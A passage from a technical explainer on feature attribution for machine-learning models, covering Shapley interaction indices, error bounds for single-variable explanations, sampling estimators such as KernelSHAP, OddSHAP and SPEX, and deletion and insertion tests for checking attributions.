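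Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap differ on x1·x2·x3, which no index of order 2 can represent exactly. When only two of the three variables are present, the true score is 0, but the Shapley-Taylor values add up to 1/3 and the Faith-Shap values to 1/6. Faith-Shap has the smaller error, but it assigns −1/6 to each single variable even though adding a variable never lowers this score.

Shapley-Taylor can fail more badly. Tsai and colleagues describe eleven people who can work on a task that requires at least two. A team earns one point per member, minus 0.2 points for every pair in it. Five people earn 3 points, but all eleven earn 11 − 0.2·55 = 0. A person working alone also earns 0, so Shapley-Taylor gives every individual 0. Completeness requires the scores of all individuals and pairs to sum to the full team's 0 points, and the pairs are all alike, so each pair gets 0 too. Faith-Shap gives each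 person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula. Faith-Shap is better for predicting what happens when some variables are missing, because it is defined for that purpose. Shapley-Taylor's scores for single variables measure only what each one does alone.

In practice, interaction indices find effects that single-variable scores miss. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley-Taylor index to 100 sentences scored by a network that rates movie reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in score. Another interaction seemed to show that "crisp" counted for more because it came at the beginning of a review. These readings are plausible, but the researchers found them by searching the results for interesting pairs.

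To save computation, they first used Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words and then calculated interactions only among those. Such a filter can discard words that interact strongly. With the invented scores above, "never" and "fails" each have a Shapley value of 0, so a filter based on those values would drop both words even though their second difference is 4. But checking every pair is rarely possible. The colour photograph from the first section has more than 11 billion pairs of input variables, and methods for long inputs, such as SPEX, have to search for the few interactions that matter.

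For some models, an explanation needs to show how inputs interact. CLIP, for example, scores how well a text matches an image. Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs into a grid and measured the share of each explanation that connected an object's name to the right photograph. With four objects, an attention-based method that scores single image patches got 0.25, which is chance level, and its extension to interactions got 0.90. The single-patch method could hardly have done better, because one map of important patches does not show which word belongs to which patch.

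### How wrong can one number per variable be?

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure the failure of single-variable explanations with an *insertion error*. Start with an input of zeros and insert the original values of the variables in a set S. The error is

|f(x with only S kept) − f(all zeros) − sum of the attributions in S|.

An explanation may also assign numbers to groups of variables. A group's number counts only when S includes all the group's members. The total insertion error is the sum of the insertion errors over all 2^d sets.

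For the loan applicant, the attribution (0.5, 0.5, 1) is wrong by 0.5 for each of the four sets that contain exactly one of salary and payslips. The total error is 2, and no other three numbers give a smaller total. For g, the same attribution has no error. The error for the loan function also drops to 0 if the explanation assigns 1 to savings and 1 to salary and payslips as a group.

You et al. extend this to a larger function, which they call a binomial because it has two terms. It has d yes-or-no variables, split into three equal sets A, B and C. The score is the product of all the variables in A and B, plus the product of all those in B and C. With three variables, this is x1·x2 + x2·x3. They prove that, at the input where every variable is 1, any explanation with one number per variable has a total insertion error at least as large as the value of a certain linear program, a type of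 optimization problem that standard software can solve.

The theorem gives a way to compute a lower bound for a particular d, but no formula for how the bound grows. You and colleagues computed it for values of d from 2 to 20 and fitted the curve

4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198·d).

They present exponential growth as a conjecture based on this fit.

The total error grows exponentially for this function. To see why, pick two variables that belong to A or B. Take any set that contains all of A and B, and consider four versions of it: with both variables, with only the first, with only the second and with neither. The score has a second difference of at least 1 over these four sets, but a sum of single-variable numbers always has a second difference of 0, so the four errors must add up to at least 1. Each of the 2^(d/3) possible selections from C gives one such group of four sets, and no set belongs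 to two groups, so the total error is at least 2^(d/3).

The smallest possible total error is also at most 2·2^(d/3), because an explanation that gives every variable 0 has that error. For 18 variables, the smallest possible total error is between 64 and 128. The fitted curve gives about 139, which is above this range, so the curve is only a rough guide.

The smallest total error grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the average error per subset shrinks towards 0. This is because the number of subsets doubles with every additional variable, while the smallest total error doubles with about every three. Eighteen variables have 262,144 subsets, so a total error of 128 averages less than 0.0005 per subset.

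The average is small because almost every subset scores 0, and an explanation that assigns 0 to every variable gives the correct score for all of those subsets. It gives the wrong score for the full input, which scores 2, so the small average is not evidence in favor of single-variable explanations.

Completeness rules out this empty explanation because it requires the numbers to add up to 2, the score of the full input. The sum for any subset plus the sum for the remaining variables must therefore also be 2. Almost always, both parts score 0, so their two errors add up to at least 2, an average of at least 1 per subset. Including the exceptions, the average error is at least 0.5 for three variables and 0.9995 for 18. For the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, which satisfy completeness, the average error rises with the number of variables but levels off at 1, half the score of the full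 input.

You et al. obtain a similar result for *deletion error*, which concerns removing sets of variables from the full input. Their example is a single product of d variables, where removing any variable lowers the output from 1 to 0. They again prove the lower bound and estimate the growth rate from a fit, which here gives an exponent of 0.665·d. This is close to the growth of 2^d, which equals e^(0.693·d). At 20 variables the fitted total is about 185,000, or 0.18 per subset, and this average also falls slowly as d increases. A single product is easy to explain for insertion, because giving every variable a score of zero produces a total error of only 1.

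These bounds limit how well the numbers for one input predict the scores of its masked versions. They do not prove the paper's conclusion that networks with one term per variable are "fundamentally incapable of modeling high-dimensional data". By definition, such a network's numbers can change with the input, so it could still compute every score correctly. The paper also describes the problem as one of correlated variables, but its proofs involve no data distribution, and the variables in these products interact whether or not they are correlated.

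Scoring the right groups of variables removes the error. For the binomial, it is enough to give a score of 1 to the group of variables in A and B, and 1 to the group in B and C. An index that scores only pairs would not be enough here, because with 18 variables each of the two groups has 12 members. You et al. prove that any polynomial has an explanation with zero insertion and deletion error that needs at most one group per term. Their proof does not guarantee that anyone can find such groups in a fitted network, or that there will be few enough to read.

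### A model built from groups

You and colleagues also built a model, called Sum-of-Parts, that learns its groups. It starts with an existing network, the backbone, whose weights stay fixed. A *group generator* selects up to 20 groups of image patches or words, each containing a fifth of the input. The backbone then scores each group separately with everything else masked. Finally, a *group selector* gives each group a weight between 0 and 1, often exactly 0, and the model's score is the weighted sum

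c1·y1 + c2·y2 + … + cm·ym,

where y is the backbone's score for a group and c is the group's weight. Training adjusts only the generator and the selector, and nobody has to label the groups.

The contributions add up exactly to the score because the model computes its score from them. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this approach changes the model and reduces its accuracy. The table compares Sum-of-Parts with the unmodified backbone on photographs (ImageNet-S), questions about short texts (MultiRC) and simulated maps of matter in the universe (CosmoGrid).

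| Task | Backbone | Sum-of-Parts |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S, error rate | 9.7% | 26.7% |
| MultiRC, error rate | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| CosmoGrid, mean squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 |

You et al. emphasize that Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the explainable models they compared, although it tied for first on MultiRC. That comparison is fair for someone who has already decided to use an explainable model, but someone who already has the backbone would lose 17 percentage points of accuracy on photographs by switching. This is presumably in part because the backbone was trained on whole photographs and now receives only a fifth of one at a time.

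On photographs, the groups overlapped with the labelled objects more than those of any competing method. The researchers also checked whether the generator was making the decision itself by encoding the answer in the shapes of the groups. They trained a second network to guess the label from the shapes alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for shapes from one of the other methods.

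The explanation can show that a group of patches contributes most of the score for "beagle", but not how those patches interacted when the backbone combined them. The generator and the selector are also neural networks that respond to the input, so masking one patch can change the groups and their weights. Subtracting a group's old contribution is therefore not enough to predict the new score.

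## How far does the computation scale with the number of variables?

A method that masks variables has to run the model on every masked input, and each run takes time when the model is large. Exact Shapley values for d variables take 2^d runs, a number with 302 digits when d is 1,000. Explaining a long text or a photograph by masking therefore means using a small sample of the possible masks.

### Why exact values need every score

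Exact Shapley values can take little computation when a method uses the model's structure. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists exact algorithms for linear models, decision trees, nearest-neighbour models and a few others. But a method that uses only the scores needs all 2^d of them, one for each mask. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these scores with nonzero weights, so it can't be known exactly if even one score is missing.

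An error in the score of one set of variables usually changes a Shapley value very little. In the Shapley value of variable i, the score of a set S that contains i has the weight 1/(d·C(d − 1, |S| − 1)), where d is the total number of variables. With 20 variables, the weight is 1/20 if S contains only i, but 1/1,847,560 if S contains ten variables. An error of one point in the score of one set of ten would therefore change the Shapley value by less than a millionth of a point. This is why a sample of the sets can give a good estimate. Many estimators deliberately include the smallest and largest sets, which have the highest individual weights.

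### Estimates from a sample of masks

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, averages over a random sample of the d! orders instead of all of them. For the loan applicant, salary adds 1 point in half of the orders and 0 in the other half. The average over 100 random orders is typically off by 0.05, and the average over 10,000 by 0.005, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled.

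Each ordering of d variables takes about d queries, so 100 orderings of 1,000 variables take about 100,000. The estimates may still not be accurate enough, because each variable's share usually shrinks as the number of variables grows. If 1,000 variables share 2 points, their average value is 0.002, and an error of 0.05 would be 25 times that size.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm by Lundberg and Lee, uses regression instead. It relies on a theorem from 1988 by Charnes and colleagues. Give each variable one number, and require the numbers to add up exactly to the difference between the full input's score and the baseline's. For every other set, of size s, compare the sum of its members' numbers with its score relative to the baseline, and weight the squared error by

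1/(s·(d − s)·C(d, s)).

The numbers that minimize the total error are the Shapley values. For the loan applicant, the six sets between the baseline and the full input all have the same weight, and the best fit is (0.5, 0.5, 1). KernelSHAP fits this regression to a sample of the sets, so each query gives some information about every variable.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that the main part of the error has the same form for weighted averages and regressions. Each estimator implicitly or explicitly uses a surrogate h, takes the Shapley values of h, and corrects them with the differences between the model and h on the sampled masks. The simplest weighted average uses h = 0, and KernelSHAP in effect uses a linear h. The error depends on how much these differences vary and on how the estimator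 chooses its masks. This description is accurate once the number of queries exceeds d by a factor that grows only as a power of log d.

A better surrogate therefore leaves less to estimate by sampling. The surrogate's own Shapley values must be easy to compute, as they are for tree models and polynomials with few terms. EASE, a method by Liu and colleagues, uses a first batch of queries to fit a preliminary surrogate and decide how to draw the remaining masks. It then chooses the final surrogate to minimize the estimated error.

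### Pairing each mask with its opposite

Many estimators query masks in pairs, where the second mask keeps exactly the variables that the first removes. Researchers had long known that this reduces the error, and Fumagalli and colleagues give a general explanation. In the Shapley value of any variable, a set and its complement have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so only the difference between their scores matters.

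The salary of the loan applicant shows how this works. The four sets that contain salary have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

| Set | Score | Score of the opposite set | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Salary and payslips | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Salary and savings | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| All three | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum of the differences is −1/3 + 0 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 1/2, the Shapley value of salary.

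Any function of the masks is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for opposite masks, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, so OddSHAP, the new estimator by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits only that part. It first fits a tree model to the paired queries to find which groups of variables matter, then runs a regression with one term per variable and extra terms for the most important odd-sized groups.

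Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other estimators on eight models with 14 to 101 variables, using roughly 100 queries per variable, and OddSHAP had the best average rank. On a crime dataset with 101 variables, using 11,126 queries, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for an improved version of KernelSHAP and 2.7 for permutation sampling. With fewer than ten queries per variable, OddSHAP skips the regression and uses the tree model's Shapley values directly, so its advantage depends on having a fairly large number of queries.

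*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses the masks one pair at a time. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for each untried mask and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. It then queries the pair of masks expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version refitted its model after nearly every query and took up to 23 hours for 2,048 queries. ShapleyOG refits only when the number of queries reaches a power of two, and was 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy overall.

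On 14 tasks with 14 to 111 variables, ShapleyOG had a lower average error than six estimators with fixed sampling schemes, including OddSHAP, at every number of queries tested from 256 to 8,192. It sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half the queries. On the larger tasks, ShapleyOG takes around a quarter of an hour to choose the masks for 8,192 queries. Rundel and colleagues estimate that it still saves time overall if each query takes at least a tenth of a second. At a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. They also ran ShapleyOG on a model with 1,024 variables, but only to test a faster way of doing its internal calculations, which does not show whether it is still more accurate than other estimators at that size.

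Neither comparison measures the estimators' error on neural networks with many variables. Measuring that error requires the exact Shapley values, and computing them for a neural network usually means querying every mask. The image and language models in these tests therefore had only 14 to 16 variables, such as the squares of a 4 by 4 grid laid over a photograph. In the OddSHAP comparison, all the models with 30 or more variables were tree models, for which a fast exact algorithm exists. Nobody can check the estimators' accuracy in the same way for a language model that reads 1,000 words.

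### Gradient methods

Integrated Gradients avoids most of this computation. A single backward pass can compute a neural network's derivatives with respect to all its input variables, and it takes only a few times as long as computing the score. For the colour photograph, Integrated Gradients with 50 points takes 50 backward passes, whereas permutation sampling would need about 150,000 queries for a single random order. If the photograph had twice as many pixels, permutation sampling would need twice as many queries. Integrated Gradients would still take 50 passes, though each would be slower if the network had to be bigger.

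*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same calculation to 1,671,587 variables, each of them a user of the social network Bluesky. Earlier work that used Shapley values to divide credit among the members of simulated societies had stopped at about 1,000. The calculation takes less than ten milliseconds for a million users, but the functions it explains are very simple. One of them is

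log(1 + average reach × average activity × average response),

where reach depends on a user's followers, activity on their posts and response on the replies they receive. Once the three averages are known, each user's share follows from a short formula. The result confirms that the number of variables is no obstacle in itself, but a neural network with a million inputs would take far longer than ten milliseconds to compute even one score.

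Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, which customers who receive only a commercial model's outputs do not have. When their results differ from Shapley values, as they do for min(x1, x2), the two methods are measuring different things. A gradient also gives only one number per variable, so it does not identify interactions between variables. Second-order Integrated Gradients can find interactions, but each additional backward pass gives only the second derivatives that involve one chosen variable. Covering all 11 billion pairs in the photograph would take about 150,000 passes for every point on the path.

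### The masked score as a sum of signs

Most software for computing interaction indices lists every group of variables up to a given size. A text of 1,000 words has about 8.3 × 10^12 groups of up to five words. Kang and colleagues report that existing benchmarks for such methods stop at about 20 variables. Their method, SPEX, searches for the important groups without listing the others.

SPEX uses another way of writing the scores of all the masks, called a Fourier expansion. Each group of variables T has a coefficient F(T). The group adds F(T) to the score if the mask keeps an even number of its members, and subtracts F(T) if the mask keeps an odd number:

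score of S = sum over all groups T of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T).

For the loan function, the constant (the coefficient of the empty group) is 3/4, the average of the eight scores. The coefficients of salary, payslips and savings are −1/4, −1/4 and −1/2. The coefficient of the pair of salary and payslips is 1/4, and those of the other three groups are 0. A group's coefficient is subtracted if an odd number of its variables are present and added if the number is even. With all three variables present, the score is therefore 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 2. Without the payslips, it is 3/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 1.

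The usual attributions can be computed from the coefficients. The Shapley value of a variable is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over the odd-sized groups that contain it. For salary this is −2 · (−1/4) = 1/2. The interaction between salary and payslips is 4 · 1/4 = 1. The second bank, with the formula 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + x3, has the same coefficients for the three variables as the first. Its constant is 1 and its coefficient for the pair is 0. The pair's coefficient provides exactly the information missing from the two banks' Shapley values.

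Kang and colleagues rejected the expansion from the previous section, whose terms count only when a whole group is present, because it magnifies noise, though it would be easier to read. Each number in that expansion is calculated by adding and subtracting many scores, so small irregularities in the scores can add up. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the masks, which keeps the effect of these irregularities small. The Fourier result is easy to convert into the more readable form afterwards.

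The expansion of any function of d variables has 2^d coefficients, as many as the function has scores, so the expansion by itself doesn't reduce the computation. SPEX relies on the expansion being sparse, meaning that all but a few coefficients are close to 0.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

To illustrate the method with the loan function, we start with four masks, which keep nothing; salary and savings; payslips and savings; and salary and payslips. Their scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1. We then reverse salary in each mask, keeping it where it was masked and masking it where it was kept. The new masks keep salary alone; savings alone; all three variables; and payslips alone. Their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 0. We label the four scores in each set s1 to s4 and combine them as follows.

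| Combination, divided by 4 | Coefficients in it | Original masks | Salary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 | constant | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| s1 − s2 + s3 − s4 | salary | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| s1 + s2 − s3 − s4 | payslips | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| s1 − s2 − s3 + s4 | savings, and the pair | −1/4 | −3/4 |

Each combination is like a bin that holds the sum of several coefficients. Reversing a variable changes the sign of every coefficient whose group contains it. The second bin changes sign, so its group must contain salary, while the third bin's group does not. The number in the fourth bin changes size, which can't happen if the bin holds only one coefficient. SPEX therefore repeats the procedure with different masks. Once savings or the pair is alone in a bin, SPEX can identify it, subtract it from the shared bin and find the other.

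For long inputs, SPEX uses 256 bins and three independent choices of masks. In each round, it reverses a set of variables chosen using an error-correcting code. The pattern of sign changes in a bin then identifies the members of the group, and the decoder can recover them even if noise has corrupted some of the signs. For groups of up to t variables, about t·log2 d rounds are enough. With t = 5 and 1,000 variables, that makes 50 rounds, compared with 1,000 for reversing one variable at a time. Fifty is close to the minimum, since telling 8.3 × 10^12 possible groups apart takes at least 43 yes-or-no answers.

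With C choices of masks and 2^b bins, the total number of queries is about

C · 2^b · t · log2 d.

The experiments used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, which gives about 26,000 queries for 100 variables and 38,000 for 1,000. The count grows slowly with the number of variables, but tens of thousands of queries for one explanation is still a lot for a large model.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two sets of questions about texts, using small language models. They measured faithfulness by how well each explanation predicted the model's score when randomly chosen words or sentences were removed. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give one number per variable. On short inputs, it did about as well as the best interaction indices, whose running time grew rapidly with length. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the most important group of three that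 SPEX found was the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. The model had to judge a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. It answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values highlighted the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been overfitted to the original puzzle. This is a reasonable guess, and one could test it by changing the vehicle and the control in the story.

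### Fewer queries with boosted trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of variables has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. The loan function fits this pattern, since salary and payslips have non-zero coefficients both separately and as a pair. To measure how often the pattern holds, they took the groups with the largest coefficients in a function and removed one variable at a time from each. On average, the remaining group's coefficient was also among the largest in more than 80% of cases.

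ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits boosted trees to the scores. Boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. A tree splits the masks on one variable, then splits the resulting parts on others, so it can find an interaction by first finding a variable that matters on its own. A simple recursion computes the trees' Fourier coefficients without querying the model again. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients and re-estimates them by regression if that improves the fit.

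On movie reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. The total time fell only to about a third for the reviews and a fifth for the captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. That is far fewer than the 2^300 possible groups but still a lot for a person to read, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single-variable scores.

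The evidence for hierarchy comes from 20 movie reviews and 20 captioned images, tested on DistilBERT and CLIP. Both models are small and do not generate text, so the evidence is narrower than the paper's description of hierarchy as a property of large language models. The coefficients came from SPEX, which ran until its surrogate was accurate, so the measurement covers only cases where SPEX works well.

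Some interactions are not hierarchical. The invented scores for "never" and "fails" depend only on whether the two words are kept or masked together, so the only non-zero Fourier coefficient is the pair's, which equals 1. SPEX would find it easily. A decision tree may never find the pair, because splitting on "never" gives two halves with the same average score and so does not improve the fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation with ten random groups of five variables and no smaller groups, where boosted trees performed poorly.

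### Attention heads and training images

The variables can also be parts of the model itself. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between positions in a text. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. They took three layers at a time and treated each of the 96 heads as a variable that they could mask by setting its output to zero. The score was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Testing 5,000 random selections of heads took about two and a half hours on one processor.

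They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep, and measured the reduced model's accuracy on the 111 remaining questions. In early, middle and late layers, the model was more accurate with the heads chosen by ProxySPEX than with those chosen by a linear surrogate or the best of 5,000 random selections. With only 111 questions, a single accuracy figure can be off by four or five percentage points, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than the size of any one difference. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a larger share of the effect in later layers.

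In another experiment, the variables were 50,000 training images, and the score was how clearly a network trained on a random half of them classified a particular test image. Each query needed its own trained network, and Butler and colleagues used 300,000 that other researchers had already trained. ProxySPEX found pairs of nearly identical training images that duplicated each other's effect, and pairs that helped more together than separately. These examples look sensible, but they are the strongest interactions for only a few test images, so they do not show how many important interactions the search missed.

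### Sparsity and random masks

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the coefficients are not sparse. If a function had thousands of similarly large coefficients, almost every one of 256 bins would contain several, and the algorithm would have almost no bins with a single coefficient to start from. A score that depends a little on every word is a simple example of such a function.

Some evidence also suggests that large groups matter in neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a Shapley estimator that assumes no interactions among five or more variables. It did very well on most of the tree models but poorly on a language model and an image model, and they found that interactions of this size remained "highly active" in the networks. SPEX, with t = 5, cannot normally decode a group of more than five. Its good results are consistent with this evidence, because many small coefficients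 of large groups can matter together even if no single one is worth finding. But a short list of small groups may leave out a real part of what the network does.

The measure of faithfulness makes such omissions hard to see. It is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average score),

calculated over random masks, 10,000 per input in the case of SPEX. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average score has 0. For the loan function, the full expansion has an R² of 1, and leaving out the pair lowers it to 0.86.

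A random mask keeps about half of the variables. Of 1,000 words, it keeps between 450 and 550 almost every time, so practically none of the test masks resemble the original text. Consider the function

x1 + x2·x3·…·x21,

where the product might represent a quotation of 20 words that the model recognizes only when it is complete. The full input scores 2. A random mask keeps all 20 words about once in a million times, so 10,000 masks have only a 1% chance of including a single such case. The surrogate x1 has an R² of about 0.999996 over all the masks, yet it predicts 1 for the full input and misses the quotation entirely. In the Fourier expansion, the product is spread over about a million coefficients, each about a millionth in size, and a sparse search would ignore them all.

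The measure also puts Shapley values at a disadvantage. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP often has a negative R² on such tests, meaning it does worse than predicting the average score for every mask. Shapley values must add up to the score of the full input, a constraint that the surrogates in these comparisons don't have when they fit the random masks. Shapley values can therefore do poorly on random masks and still be correct as shares of the full score.

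Another test of SPEX and ProxySPEX starts from the full input, masks the few variables with the most combined influence according to the explanation, and measures how much the model's output changes. On long inputs, masking the variables selected by SPEX changed the output more than masking those selected by single-variable methods. ProxySPEX's selections also changed it more than a linear surrogate's, so the groups that the two methods find are not merely an effect of random masking. The test still can't reveal an important group that both the explanation and its competitors missed.

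### A million DNA bases

AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million DNA bases as input and predicts, among other things, how active the genes in that stretch are. A common way to explain such a model is in silico mutagenesis, which changes each base in turn to each of the three alternatives and records the effect on the prediction. A million bases require 3 million queries, which would take about 35 days on one processor if each query took one second.

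This is the leave-one-out method applied to DNA, and it misses effects that have a backup. If either of two sites is enough to switch on a gene, changing only one does nothing, as with the couple whose score is their larger income. Finding the backup requires changing both sites at once. There are about 5 × 10^11 pairs of positions and nine combinations of changes for each pair, so testing every combination at the same speed would take more than 140,000 years.

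A gradient estimates the effects of all 3 million single changes in one backward pass. The estimates rely on the score changing at a constant rate from one letter to another. That is a large step, so they are best used to choose where to run in silico mutagenesis. A window of 200 bases needs only 600 single changes and about 180,000 double changes, which would take a little over two days.

With 256 bins, SPEX would need 77,000 queries for a million variables by its formula, twice as many as for 1,000. However, 256 bins can handle at most a few hundred large coefficients. If 10,000 bases each had a noticeable effect, SPEX would need many more bins. With 16,384, it would need 4.9 million queries, more than in silico mutagenesis. The experiments with ProxySPEX mostly used between two and eight times d·log2 d masks, which would be 40 to 160 million for a million variables. Random masks are a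 particular problem for DNA because replacing half of the bases destroys nearly every site that the model could recognize, so most queries would score sequences with few or no such sites left.

### What grouping gains and hides

Grouping the variables is the usual way to make such a problem manageable. A million bases become 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bases, which SPEX could search with about 38,000 queries, or 11 hours at one second per query. The tests above also used groups, with squares of a photograph or whole sentences as the variables. This saves many queries, but the results then describe the groups, and dividing a group's score among its members requires more queries.

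Grouping variables can remove an interaction or create one. If the loan application's variables are grouped into savings and "salary with payslips", the applicant at (1, 1, 1) gets 1 point for each group, with no interaction. This explanation is clear and correct, but it is the same for the second bank, which would still have approved her without her salary. If the groups are instead salary alone and "payslips with savings", they interact because salary is separated from the payslips it depends on. In DNA, a block boundary in the middle of a site has the same effect.

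The total Shapley value of a set of variables can depend on how the variables are grouped. In the product x1·x2·x3, each variable has a Shapley value of 1/3, so x1 and x2 together have 2/3. If x1 and x2 are treated as one group, the group and x3 each get 1/2. Two reports on the same model and the same photograph can therefore give different values for the contribution of a dog's head because one divides the rest of the picture into more pieces.

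Leaving variables out is riskier than grouping them. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* compares an attribution over all the Bluesky users with one over a sample of 100. For one topic, the 10% of users with the most followers got 24% of the credit in the full calculation and 48% in the sample. Much of this difference arose because the sample contained only users from the most visible 5%. Random samples of 100 did not generally inflate the share of the most-followed users. The comparison still applies to anyone who selects the variables that look important and then reports their share of the score.

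A search can also start with large blocks and divide only those that seem to matter. Ten rounds of halving reduce a block of 1,000 bases to single bases, so the search needs few queries if the important bases are concentrated in a few places. However, it can miss effects that cancel. If one site raises the score by a point and another site in the same block lowers it by a point, masking the whole block leaves the score unchanged, so the search doesn't divide that block.

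## How can an attribution be checked against the model?

Comparing an estimate with the exact Shapley value checks only the arithmetic, not whether the attribution describes what the model relied on. Different methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation is 1 for two identical rankings and around 0 for two unrelated ones. For example, moving the top variable in a ranking of ten to last place gives a correlation of 0.45 with the original ranking.

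Two methods can disagree and both be correct. For example, the refused loan applicant's gradient is very different from her Shapley values relative to the approved applicant, but neither is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence that methods explain a decision, since LIME and the gradient agree on this applicant but don't explain why she was refused.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that importance to a model has to be estimated because the true answer is unknown. For photographs, researchers often use people's judgement in place of the true answer. In the "pointing game", an explanation scores a hit if the pixel it rates most important lies inside a box that someone has drawn around the object.

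Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that a classifier may recognize a car partly by the road beneath it. The pointing game would then count an explanation that correctly highlighted the road as a miss. A miss can therefore mean either that the explanation is bad or that it is a good explanation of a model that relies on strange features, which are what people most want explanations to uncover.

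The loan function has no single correct attribution, even though its formula is known, because the attribution depends on the baseline and the masking rule. Researchers therefore test only whether changing the input or the model has the effect they would expect from the attribution.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests change the variables in the order of their attributions. *Deletion* starts from the full input, removes the variables from most to least important, and plots the model's score against the share removed. *Insertion* starts from a baseline and adds the variables in the same order. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues summarize each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

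The attribution (0.5, 0.5, 1) for the approved loan applicant ranks savings first. When savings, then salary, then payslips are removed, her score goes from 2 to 1, 0 and 0. When savings are removed last, it falls more slowly, from 2 to 1, 1 and 0, so the test correctly rates the first ranking higher. But the test uses only the ranking, so the attribution (0.01, 0.01, 50) would do just as well, although its numbers do not add up to her score.

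Removed pixels also have to be replaced with something. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, because the classifier might classify an oval patch of the original on a plain canvas as a balloon, and the score would then reflect the patch's shape.

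The deletion and insertion tests can favour different methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) ran both tests on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The table shows some of the results. RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with the tests, rates each pixel by the model's average score on randomly masked copies of the image that keep that pixel.

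| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such differences partly to the shape of the maps. Deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones because they add more of the secondary evidence early. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real input and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image. The argument is reasonable, though the paper also proposes a method that does best on deletion.

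Substitutes can cause the same conflict in a model with only three variables. Suppose a bank scores couples by their larger income plus 0.6 times their savings, max(x1, x2) + 0.6·x3, and a couple has the value 1 for all three. The best ranking for insertion starts with one of the incomes, which adds 1 point to the score. The best ranking for deletion starts with savings, because removing one income changes nothing while the other remains. No ranking is best on both tests, so a method can score below the best on one of them without having made a mistake.

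### Deletion makes off-data inputs

Replacing thousands of pixels in a photograph with grey makes it unlike anything in the training data. If the classifier's score then falls, the cause may be this difference or the loss of pixels that mattered.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy can fall because altered images look unfamiliar to the model. They tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, on images in which a random 90% of the pixels had been replaced with the average colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original fall came from their unfamiliar appearance.

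A steep fall in a deletion curve is hard to interpret on its own as evidence for the attribution, because random deletion also produces a steep fall. A report of such a test should at least include the curve for a random ranking.

### Retraining after removal

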